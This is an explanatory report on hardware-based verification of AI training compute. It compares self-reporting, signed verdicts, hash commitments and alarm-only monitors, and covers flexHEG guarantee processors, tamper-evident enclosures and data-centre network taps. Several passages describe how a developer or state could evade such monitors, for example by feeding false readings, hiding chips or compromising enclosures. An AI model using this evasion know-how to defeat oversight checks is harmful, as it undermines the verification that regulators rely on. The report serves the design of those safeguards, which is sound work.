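# Violation-only reporting in hardware oversight of AI training

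## What violation-only reporting is and what it would replace

Violation-only reporting is a way of overseeing AI training. A monitor located with the hardware checks the activity there against a rule and sends an outside party a message only when it finds a breach. The monitor can be on-chip (inside the AI chip or its enclosure) or on-premise (elsewhere in the data centre). Both kinds are hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or on AI hardware that help to check or enforce a rule. Such mechanisms are common in other products. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the examples of the iPhone, which has one that blocks unauthorised applications, and Google, which uses one to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

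Suppose a rule bars any training run from using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication, and the total is the usual measure of the computing in a training run. A developer owns 100,000 chips, and a monitor in its data centre counts the operations in each run. If every chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the cluster would reach the cap after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Under violation-only reporting, the monitor sends the regulator one message if the run passes the cap and nothing before then. Until that point the regulator receives no power readings or running total, and does not know that a run is under way. If the developer stops on day 25, the regulator never learns of the run. Researchers call the developer the prover, the party that owns or runs the hardware and must show that it complies. The regulator is the verifier,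 the party that wants the evidence. Under a treaty, both could be states.

Thresholds of this size come from real law. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cite US Executive Order 14110, which from October 2023 until January 2025 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵. The lower figure is now disputed in the United States too. David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, objected on 30 November 2026 that such a cutoff could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The American order and the European act attach duties to large runs without forbidding them, so the cap in the example is stricter than either. Both also depend on numbers that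 developers supply themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the EU, US and UK approaches and found that none of them independently checks, by technical means, whether the figures are accurate or whether developers have disclosed every relevant run. Self-reporting by developers is therefore the first thing that violation-only reporting would replace.

### What leaves the building

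A verifier who wants more than that word could ask for several other things, which are easiest to compare by what leaves the data centre.

| Design | What leaves the building | When |
|---|---|---|
| Raw telemetry | Unfiltered measurements of the hardware | All the time |
| Periodic declaration | The developer's account of its computing | On a schedule |
| Signed verdict | A pass or a fail, with a signature from the hardware | On a schedule or on request |
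| Challengeable commitments | Hashes that fix the records without revealing them | All the time, with spot checks later |
| Alarm only | One message about a breach | Only after a breach |
| Block without report | Nothing | Never |

Rahman and Tajdari collected raw telemetry by reading nine counters in Nvidia chips once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. For the 100,000 chips in the example, that would come to about 78 billion readings a day. The verifier has to do all the judging, but it also keeps the readings and can retest old ones when someone develops a better test. If the monitor sends only an alarm, there are no past readings to retest unless it also stores them on site.

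Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a current plan for periodic declarations. Each company would log its workloads in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), sort them by purpose and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check the result. In one sample disclosure, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. They consider their baseline method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

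Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI development, short of switching the chips off, needs records like these. Part of the argument is that if a regime only delays large training runs, research on better algorithms continues, and the accumulated progress may arrive in a burst once the runs resume. This counts against relying on an alarm alone, because an alarm on a FLOP cap would not report research that no rule covers.

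A signed verdict reveals much less than a declaration. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how one could be produced. Each device issues a receipt for the FLOP it contributed to some intermediate result. Receipts for X, Y and Z FLOP from devices A, B and C are combined into a single receipt for X + Y + Z, which is then reduced to a claim that the result took less than L FLOP. The verifier receives only that last claim. A broader version would certify that a set of devices had complied with a given ruleset at all times up to a given date. This is the closest scheme to violation-only reporting, since both reduce months of activity to a yes or a no. But the verifier expects a signed yes when the rules are followed and notices if it doesn't arrive, whereas violation-only reporting sends nothing in that case, so the verifier can't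 tell a missing alarm from perfect compliance.

Commitments rely on hash functions, which turn a record of any length into a short string called a hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the record from the hash or find a second record that produces it. A prover who hands over the hash therefore commits to the record without revealing it. The verifier can later choose some hashes and demand the records behind them, and an altered record will not match its hash. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose applying this to all traffic entering and leaving a data centre in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The verifier gets the hashes, the prover keeps the plaintext, and the demanded records go to a secure checking facility where the verifier does not read them directly.

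The verifier can detect misreporting with relatively few spot checks. If the prover has misreported a fraction p of the records, a verifier that makes k random challenges will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 3,200 challenges, the verifier has a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

Hardware that blocks a violation does not need to report it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, in which an authority issues a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows until its owner obtains another key. Petrie and colleagues propose flexHEG, a sealed chip-side processor. Their original vision went further than licensing, with the chip enforcing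 an agreed ruleset and sending nothing back to any authority. They now think this infeasible for early versions, partly because a chip cannot observe malicious intent.

The choice between a block and an alarm depends largely on the consequences of a mistake. A mistaken block immediately halts a lawful run, while a mistaken alarm leads the regulator to pursue a developer who did nothing wrong, though the run can continue. But a correct alarm arrives only after the developer has broken a rule, so alarms suit rules where the verifier can still do something about a breach.

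Most published proposals mix these designs. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes hashes for the computing and a minimal verdict after each audit. Sensors that check the servers for suspicious radio or sound emissions would send the verifier nothing "other than an alarm in case of a violation". That wording comes closest to the idea, but it concerns hidden transmissions, a much narrower matter than the size of a training run. These proposals do not use the phrase "violation-only reporting", which is a descriptive label for something that mostly appears as one component of a larger system.

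### From a measurement to someone who acts

Every version of violation-only reporting needs a measurement, a rule that a machine can apply, a protected place to apply it, a message, and a recipient who acts. If anything fails before the message is sent, the recipient receives nothing, which is also what happens when there is no violation.

For a FLOP cap, O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting clock cycles or measuring some other indicator of activity. Today's counters would not be enough by themselves, because anyone with privileged control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore requires that, wherever the suspected party owns the machines, the owner cannot switch the readings off, alter them or feed in invented ones.

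The rule has to be exact, because no person looks at the evidence before the monitor decides. Even for a rule like "No run above 10²⁶ FLOP", the monitor must work out which operations on which chips belong to one run, and count each operation only once. Petrie and colleagues doubt that devices could automatically check certain notions of a model being "safe", since nobody can state them precisely. Cankaya objects that the quantities that are easy to count don't measure what matters. A model's total training FLOP, for example, is little help in telling whether a developer is running an unapproved model or using an approved one for a forbidden purpose.

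The protected place most often proposed is a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator cannot read or change the code and data inside. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the work on chip security has gone into defending users against outsiders, whereas in oversight the user may be the attacker and has the machine on site. CNAS cautions that commercial mechanisms typically do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

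The message needs proof of its origin, which attestation provides. The device makes a statement about the software it is running or the state it is in, and signs it with a key held in its hardware. In the procedure that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the device creates a pair of keys, ideally in a dedicated security module. It keeps the private key and shares the public key with the verifier beforehand. A TEE collects measurements, such as which firmware the device has loaded, and the module signs them with the private key. The verifier uses the public key to check that the measurements came from that device.

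The signature does not correct a wrong measurement, and it provides no information about chips that never signed anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that hardware could produce trustworthy attestations about who is running what, where and how much, but only if the hardware itself is trusted, which is most of the difficulty for rival states.

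*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends pairing verification with follow-up investigation, since methods that detect violations do not enforce anything on their own. Between states, that investigation may never happen. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University (2026) observes that governments historically have not used formal challenge inspections when the violator has a great-power patron. In its proposal, anomalies in computing trigger the inspection automatically, so no government has to make the accusation. An alarm-only monitor would fit this arrangement well, provided the parties agree in advance on what an alarm triggers.

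### Why one side wants to send less and the other wants more

Developers have commercial reasons not to share raw activity data because, as Cankaya notes, the evidence of what ran on their machines contains business secrets and customers' data. Even figures on how hard the chips are working need careful handling. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* lists model architectures, training data and application logic among the things such monitoring must not leak.

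Petrie and colleagues also argue that current approaches to mutual verification between states would require so much openness that they could compromise national security, and could even speed up a race by passing technology between the competitors. O'Gara and colleagues worry that an authority with too much access to chip activity could drift into surveillance. The Clipper chip is a precedent for that worry. According to CNAS, this device from the US National Security Agency purported to improve security but contained a back door that let officials reach private data.

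The strength of these reasons for an alarm-only channel depends on what the monitor has to read. Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine counters as privacy-preserving, since they register physical effects such as power and heat and give no access to code, weights or training data. If counters like these are enough to apply the rule, a developer reveals relatively little by sending out the readings, so the case for withholding them is weak. The case is much stronger for a rule about training data or the uses of a model, because the monitor must then examine what the developer wants to protect. Even then, the monitor still reads everything, and the design only limits what it can send.

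Verifiers have reasons to distrust self-reports. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Dean and Larsen favour declarations, but they say the remaining risks include deception by executives and conspiracies inside a company that its leaders do not know about.

A report can also be inadequate even if no one lies. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that METR considered weak evidence about the overall level of risk. This suggests that outsiders will want something they can check for themselves, though a disagreement about reasoning is poor evidence that a developer would misstate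 a FLOP count. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes privacy-preserving monitoring in hardware as an emerging alternative to self-reports that is more reliable and more trustworthy but still unproven at scale.

Under violation-only reporting, the developer discloses almost nothing, and the verifier receives an automated assessment instead of the company's own. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on four questions.

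The verifier must trust whoever built and guards the monitor, and the developer must trust the monitor to send out nothing but reports of violations.

Another question is whether tampering would show. Hardware can be tamper-evident, so that opening or altering it leaves a detectable trace, or tamper-responsive, so that it disables itself or erases its keys. Neither property helps with chips that the monitor never covered, so the verifier also needs completeness, the assurance that the monitor covers all relevant computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) even suggests checking the design of data centres for concealed rooms full of chips.

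An alarm can also be a false positive, triggered by activity that broke no rule. Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate breach. But if a cheater can pass off a genuine alarm as a malfunction, the threat of detection is a weaker deterrent.

Developers, and the governments behind them, would weigh more than secrecy in deciding whether to accept the monitor at all. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on the system costing less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

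## Designs that check inside the chip

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), the sealed chip-side processor that Petrie and colleagues propose, is the most thoroughly described public design for a monitor inside the chip. AI researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the concept, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on it, published in April 2025. In *flexHEG*, a February 2025 talk, Dalrymple described it as a set of security requirements for hardware, including that the device must not give anyone a covert channel for surveillance.

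The paper works out most of the parts that violation-only reporting would need, but it does not propose such reporting, and some of its design choices count against the idea.

### The guarantee processor and the secure enclosure

A flexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that observes what the AI chip is doing and checks it against a rule. The secure enclosure is a sealed casing that protects the processor and the chip from tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) keeps the two separate, partly so that different parties can design and manufacture them.

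The main reason for adding a processor is that outsiders can't easily audit an AI chip, because it is very complex and its design is secret. A guarantee processor can be smaller, simpler and slower, and its maker can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Inspectors could then pick finished processors at random, scan them and compare them with the published design. Ideally the processor would be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so it could spot-check the chip's results.

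Rival states might still suspect a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One of their answers is to put two processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, and lock the device if the processors' outputs differ. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. Neither side would then have to trust the other's parts, but Petrie and Aarne warn that every extra processor is another component that someone could compromise to sabotage the chip.

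The processor's position affects how far anyone can rely on its measurements. Petrie and Aarne prefer what they call an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the chip. The processor can then treat the chip as a black box. A device plugged in at the side is easier to install, but an attacker can more easily feed it false readings. For existing hardware, they favour replacing the network interface controller, which connects each chip to the wider cluster and which some operators already replace with their own version. But this controller does not carry the much faster traffic between chips in the same rack, so an interlock there would see less than one built into the chip.

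### Counting one training run across many chips

The rule is again that no run may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the cluster again has 100,000 chips. Each chip does only a small part of the work, so the interlocks have to combine their counts. Petrie and Aarne sketch a method for doing this.

The operator first switches each chip off for long enough to clear its memory. When a chip restarts, its interlock creates a new session ID and sets a counter to zero. The interlock then counts the chip's operations, which it could do by reading the chip's performance counters, scanning the code the chip executes, or estimating from power use.

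During training, the chips constantly exchange results. Whenever a chip sends data, its interlock attaches a log. The log lists every chip whose work could have contributed to that data, along with the number of operations counted for each. The receiving chip's interlock adds any chips missing from its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. The log is small, at roughly 30 megabytes for a million chips and so about 3 megabytes for the cluster in the example.

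To apply the rule, an interlock adds up its entries and compares the sum with the cap of 10²⁶. In the example, the sum would reach the cap once the 100,000 entries averaged 10²¹. Any interlock can do this, so there is no central monitor. An interlock's figures for distant chips may be slightly out of date, but they include nearly all the work that could have affected the data it holds. Petrie and Aarne note a possible exception for work towards messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate reasoning examples for training.

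Data from outside the cluster is a harder problem, because it could contain the results of an earlier run. The interlock therefore logs the data's hash and size. An auditor could then confirm that they had inspected the data. Alternatively, the hardware could accept only data whose hash is already some months old, as shown by an auditor's statement or a public blockchain. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a three-month delay and a cap of 10²⁶, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷. Under either remedy, a developer who has broken no rule must still deal with an auditor or publish hashes, so this part of the check does not fit a system in which outsiders receive only alarms.

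Petrie and colleagues also note that the devices can't easily detect whether a network is a complete system or one module of a larger one. A developer could keep each network under the cap but combine them into a system that exceeds it. They suggest setting limits low enough to allow for this and having developers report basic facts about their runs.

The device could report the count in several forms. Data exported from the cluster can carry a signed certificate with the full log, so that someone who later combines two results does not count shared work twice. The devices can also reduce the log to the verdict described earlier. Violation-only reporting would replace both with an alarm.

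Reporting only violations would be a larger change to flexHEG than it seems. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the owner sends the certificate, either freely or because a government demands it, and the device almost never forces the owner to send anything. They don't want flexHEG's basic functions to rely on "phoning home". Leaving the sending to the owner works for certificates because an owner who has kept the rule wants to prove it. But an alarm would show that the owner has broken the rule, so the device would have to send it against the owner's wishes. It is not clear how it could. Petrie and colleagues point out that a remote "stop" signal is unreliable because the owner controls what information reaches the device, and the owner can usually control what leaves it too.

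### Four ways of checking a workload

FLOP counting is a fairly easy case because a short log is enough to apply the rule. For rules in general, Petrie and Aarne describe four approaches: logs for auditors, automated scanning, declarations by the developer, and a restricted software framework.

With logging, the system takes snapshots of the chip's memory at random moments and stores their hashes securely in hardware. At an audit, the developer provides the full snapshots and the code and input data that explain how the chip got from one to the next. This is far from violation-only reporting, because auditors see the workload in detail whether or not anything is wrong. Checking it could also take skilled engineers a lot of time.

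Two variants reveal less. In the first, the developer keeps the logs on site, like an aircraft's black box, and exports them only if someone needs to check them after an incident. As with violation-only reporting, nothing leaves the site in normal times. But investigators would check the logs only after an incident that people notice, so a breach with no visible consequences could go undetected indefinitely. An alarm would help catch such breaches, and investigators could use the logs to check whether the alarm was right. The second variant gives regulators the logs after a set delay, when the developer has less to fear from leaks. It doesn't depend on anyone noticing a breach, but regulators eventually receive all the logs, including those of developers who followed the rules.

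Automated local scanning comes closest to violation-only reporting. The guarantee processor classifies an ordinary workload as compliant or not, using signals such as clock cycles, power consumption, memory use and the pattern of communication between chips. The developer doesn't have to change anything, and the processor only needs to output the verdict. It could also run a language model to check the chip's activity logs for attempts to disguise a workload. Because the scanner relies on typical patterns, it will flag some compliant workloads and miss some violations, and experiments are needed to measure how often.

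Scanning also works better against a cheater who does not know exactly what the scanner looks for. Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep this secret from a state, and some agreements would require the method to be public. As a partial remedy, they suggest updating the scanner from time to time and rerunning it on old logs, which may catch cheaters who escaped earlier scans.

A compute graph declaration requires more of the developer, who must describe to the guarantee processor each operation and data transfer. The developer can declare the whole workload in advance or each step as it happens. Declaring it in advance does not suit some common model designs, in which the data determine which parts of the network run. To check the declaration, the processor recalculates a random portion of the results. The detailed description stays on the device, so the device could still send out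 either a certificate or only an alarm. The advantage over scanning is that the processor checks a specific claim instead of inferring the workload from patterns.

The difficulty is the volume of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would generate about 10 kilobytes of description a second. For 100,000 chips that is a gigabyte a second, or about 2.5 petabytes by the time the run in the example reached the cap. No single device could hold this, so the processors would have to split the analysis. Petrie and Aarne think step-by-step declarations with automatic checking would be the most significant breakthrough of the four, but need substantial research first.

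The last approach is to let developers use the hardware only through a software framework with limited functions. If the framework has no function for a forbidden operation, nobody can carry it out, so there is no violation to report. This form of blocking avoids false positives, but developers must adapt their work to the framework. A looser framework might only require developers to enter facts such as the size of the model, which would make some rules trivial to check and could serve as input to an alarm.

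### Tamper evidence and tamper response

These checks offer little assurance if the owner can open the enclosure and alter the processor. How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the owner has promised. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who are willing to break an agreement openly.

For claims about past use, they consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient. To run a large forbidden workload undetected, a cheater would have to tamper with many chips and leave no trace on any that inspectors might examine. If inspectors find a trace, they know not to rely on that chip's records, so the enclosure does not have to respond when someone opens it.

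A seal that only reveals tampering is not enough to enforce a promise about future use, because a state that openly abandons an agreement doesn't care whether inspectors later find the seal broken and could go on using the chips. The enclosure must therefore be tamper-responsive, meaning that it permanently disables the chip before anyone can remove the controls. One option is to embed a conductive mesh in the walls and monitor its electrical properties, which change when someone cuts it. Capacitors could then discharge a damaging voltage into the chip.

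Violation-only reporting is about what has already happened, so tamper evidence should be enough for it, provided that someone inspects the devices. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) expressed the early hope that local checking would remove the need for central chip registries, geolocation and even human inspections. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues thought that early versions would probably need occasional inspections in practice, and that inspectors would need a registry of each device's owner and location.

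Tamper response can make alarms less reliable. When the enclosure detects a breach, it may erase the key that the device uses to sign its messages. A device that has lost its key can't sign an alarm, and a verifier who expects only alarms will not notice. Petrie and Aarne suggest protecting confidential data by having each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal and investigating any chip that misses one. The same signal would help a verifier notice that a device has lost its key. It need not reveal anything about the workload, but the system would no longer report only violations.

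The evidence on how well enclosures resist tampering comes from much smaller devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest physical security rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. They knew of no publicly reported break of these products, although researchers had broken an older IBM device, and they thought nation states could probably compromise even the best enclosures. The cost per chip is hard to estimate but matters a great deal, because breaking the FLOP cap would mean compromising thousands of chips.

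AI chips are also harder to seal. They give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so their enclosures must let air or liquid in and out. They also break down often. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 chips, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and the company attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware issues. If technicians must keep opening enclosures for repairs, inspectors will find it harder to tell maintenance from tampering. Sealing a whole rack with spare chips inside would reduce repairs, but an attacker who got into one enclosure would then reach many chips.

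### Blocking a violation instead of reporting it

A flexHEG that can detect when a run is about to pass the cap could also stop it. Petrie and colleagues give several arguments for blocking runs this way. A report is useful only if someone can punish the violator, and punishment does little against a terrorist group that is indifferent to it or a powerful state that can resist it, whereas a block works without punishment. Blocking can also be more private, since no authority needs to receive any information. And it makes promises last longer, because a state could not leave an agreement just by changing its mind, although a state with its own chip factories could leave gradually by producing chips without flexHEGs.

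The main argument against blocking is that it gives whoever sets the rules great power over other people's computers at very little cost. States might see this as violating their sovereignty. Devices that only verify give governments no new coercive power.

The designs also differ in how they handle updates. If a device issues certificates, its owner can be free to decide when to install a new ruleset, because each certificate shows which version the device applied. A blocking device must force the update, for example by refusing to run without a fresh licence, or its owner could keep the old rules. Violation-only reporting has the same problem as blocking, because the verifier can't tell whether a silent device is still applying an old ruleset.

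Reports may be enough if they arrive early. In a simple game-theoretic model, Petrie and colleagues found that an agreement between states could be stable if detection came soon enough to keep a cheater's chance of winning the AI race at 75% or less. The states would also have to put the risk of catastrophe without coordination at 10% or more, and not see winning as vastly better than the existing balance of power. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, including that each state's choice is all or nothing. Still, the importance of timing is a point in favour of alarms, since an alarm could arrive on the day a run passed the cap, while an audit might come months later.

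Petrie and colleagues also describe a middle course, which they call a binding commitment. The owner chooses to lock a set of chips to certain rules for a fixed period, cannot undo the lock, and can prove to others that it is in place. Two rivals could each commit on condition that the other did the same. For early versions of flexHEG, Petrie and colleagues favour verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and no forced updates. They therefore retreat from their original vision towards certificates of compliance rather than reports of violations.

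### Weight snapshots and signed certificates

Two other proposals have people outside the chip decide whether a violation has occurred. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that firmware save snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. As Ansari describes the scheme, the chip would periodically hash the snapshots and store the hashes or send them to a server the verifier trusted. Inspectors would later test the logs from a sample of chips against a transcript of the training run. Shavit thought zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a claim without revealing the data behind it, were too inefficient at this scale. He suggested that both sides agree on a neutral cluster to run the tests, and left provably secure and efficient protocols to future work.

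Shavit's chip doesn't test for rule violations, so it can't raise a false alarm. However, inspectors have to visit even when they suspect nothing, and they discover a breach only when they inspect the right chips. FlexHEG's logging option builds directly on this idea and protects the records better.

O'Gara and colleagues propose signed certificates that state, for example, the size of a workload or how many hours a device has been active. The chip needs a protected meter and a signing key, but it does not need to contain the rule. This design is therefore simpler than a flexHEG, and a regulator can change the threshold without changing the hardware. But the regulator learns the actual quantities, even for developers well below the limit.

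The regulator also has to know which chips took part in a run. O'Gara and colleagues warn that developers might otherwise report selectively, and that spreading work over several data centres would make the total hard to see. Petrie and colleagues suggest accounting for all of a data centre's capacity. If the certified workloads and idle time add up to everything the chips could have done, those chips had no capacity left for a hidden run. A system that reports only violations doesn't produce the figures needed for this calculation.

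### How close the hardware is

Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEGs built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, from when a manufacturer starts work. They allow 1 to 4 years to add the feature to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the new chips would therefore finish displacing the others between mid-2030 and late 2034. The second range assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing quickly. If growth slowed, older chips would remain useful for longer.

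Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build this decade. So they also considered firmware updates and parts that operators could add to existing machines, which might take 2 to 4 years if integration was straightforward. Both are less secure than hardware built into the chip.

In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering and flexHEG-based claims as "requires R&D", the third of four grades from currently deployable to speculative. This grade means that a mechanism is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. The rating covers three different ways to build a meter. FlexHEG puts the checking in one protected processor, which is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. An earlier design by Petrie scatters some 10,000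 tiny security blocks across the chip. They would take up less than 1% of the area of an Nvidia H100, but no single enclosure protects them. The cheapest option is to reuse the H100's existing performance counters. Ansari considers this the weakest against a determined cheater, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and suggests it only for domestic regulation where providers cooperate.

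The idea has some funding, but little is public about results. In an essay for the think tank IFP, flexHEG's developers proposed a three-year programme, costing around $30 million, aimed at a mature prototype that works in a realistic environment. Industry would then have to turn it into a product. The developers argued that companies were unlikely to develop the technology in time on their own, since none has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives.

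Some of the parts are being developed separately. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the chip. In a hiring post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes TamperSec, a company developing enclosures meant to prevent even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, but a job advertisement is not evidence that they do. At the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference, a speaker presented tamper protection for AI chips and other valuable hardware as suitable for immediate deployment.

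Commercial chips have also gained better protection for data moving between them, which flexHEG needs because the interlocks' FLOP logs are reliable only if nobody can alter them in transit. In early 2025, Nvidia's hardware protection did not yet extend across many chips. According to TechVerda's *Nvidia's Rubin*, the Vera Rubin system that Nvidia unveiled in 2026 encrypts every connection in a rack of 72 AI chips. This encryption protects customers' data but does not check compliance with any rule, and a frontier training run using the 100,000 chips in the example would fill more than a thousand such racks.

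None of these projects combines a guarantee processor, an enclosure and an automatic rule check in a working AI chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly concludes that full governance built into the chip is not yet available for most hardware. In the most direct recent test of local checking, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil outside an AI chip to record the current flowing into it and found that this could be used to identify training the operator had not declared. Others would build on security features that chips already have. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending these features to an entire data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access, so that protection no longer depends on sealing every chip.

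## Designs that check inside the data centre

A monitor outside the chip could be ready years sooner than one inside it. Cankaya wants a system that operators could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, mostly using parts that are already on sale. It is meant for an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. The design assumes that the prover is a government secretly conspiring with all its domestic companies to break the rules, and that the verifier is a similar alliance hoping to steal the prover's models, code and data.

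The design applies the commitments described earlier to everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. It is a working draft, and nobody has built a prototype of the whole system.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The servers that answer it belong to a pod, a group of a few hundred AI chips that can communicate with the outside only through monitored links. A network tap, a device that copies traffic without interrupting it, sits on the link that carries the question and the answer. The tap copies everything on the link, including files and other customers' requests, without interpreting any of it. It divides the stream into groups of packets, hashes each group and sends out the hashes. Cankaya would build the tap from fixed circuits with no software, which would leave an attacker very little to exploit.

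The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, so the prover and the verifier receive and store the same ones. The prover also recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sends out nothing else. The tap does not send timestamps, because someone could hide data in their last digits. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive. The prover keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which question, answer or file.

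Most requests are not examined further, but the verifier can challenge a random selection of hashes, even long afterwards. It sends the challenge down a one-way link to an isolated room in the prover's data centre, and the prover has to supply the matching traffic to computers there. Those computers check that the traffic produces the hashes the verifier already holds, reassemble the question and answer, and run the declared model again to see if it gives the same answer. They then apply the agreed rules, for example that the model is on an approved list and that the answer did not serve a forbidden purpose. Both sides then receive a short result.

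Running the model again is a strong test only if an honest prover's answer will match exactly. Chips round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the result slightly. Cankaya would have the prover record whatever affects the rounding: the type of chip, the model's exact weights, how the chips shared the work, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests changes while a model is in service, so the extra record is small. Cankaya has reproduced a small model's calculations exactly this way, though not yet efficiently.

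Deciding whether an answer served a forbidden purpose takes judgement. Language models could do this inspection, but no one yet knows how well they would resist deliberate manipulation. As with flexHEG's scanner, the verifier could later retest old records with better software.

A challenge can also end early. The prover fails if it can't supply traffic that matches the hashes. If the model gives a different answer the second time, the prover may have lied about the computation or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties investigate. They also investigate if the computers in the room disagree, and then no result leaves the room. Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve, since that is partly a political question.

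### Which parts report only violations

Only the leak sensors mentioned earlier, which send nothing but an alarm about suspicious radio or sound emissions, are violation-only in the strict sense.

The compliance check comes close to violation-only reporting. If it finds nothing wrong, the default result contains only the hashes that the verifier challenged, which the verifier already had. If it finds a problem, the result could point to the hashes of the suspect records. The verifier therefore learns details only about suspected breaches, but it still receives a message after every completed check, and hashes of the traffic leave the data centre continuously, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

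The room could instead report only failed checks. This would give the prover hardly any more privacy, because a pass reveals only that the check took place. But the verifier would lose a safeguard, because a prover who disables the monitoring equipment must forge its output if passes are reported, or the verifier will notice that the reports have stopped. An "all OK" signal would give flexHEG the same safeguard. The leak sensors lack it, so they depend on continuous surveillance of their cabling and on random inspections by both sides.

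These designs have not solved the problem of getting an alarm past the prover either. Cankaya leaves open what kind of alarm channel would be secure against a hostile state if the processors in a tap disagreed.

### How rivals could share the same checks

The computers in the isolated room handle the prover's secrets and produce the result that the verifier relies on, so each side has reason to fear tampering by the other. A chip that both sides trust would solve this, but Cankaya urges researchers to give that goal a much lower priority. Researchers have demonstrated malicious changes to chips that are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

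Cankaya would instead put at least three sets of computers in the room, with different hardware, software and suppliers. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each trust one set. All the sets would receive the same inputs, and a result would leave the room only if they all produced it. To get a false result out, an attacker would have to corrupt every set in the same way. One side could still block a true result by making its own computers produce a different one, but that would trigger an investigation. The parties would agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate, since a deliberate fault can leak information.

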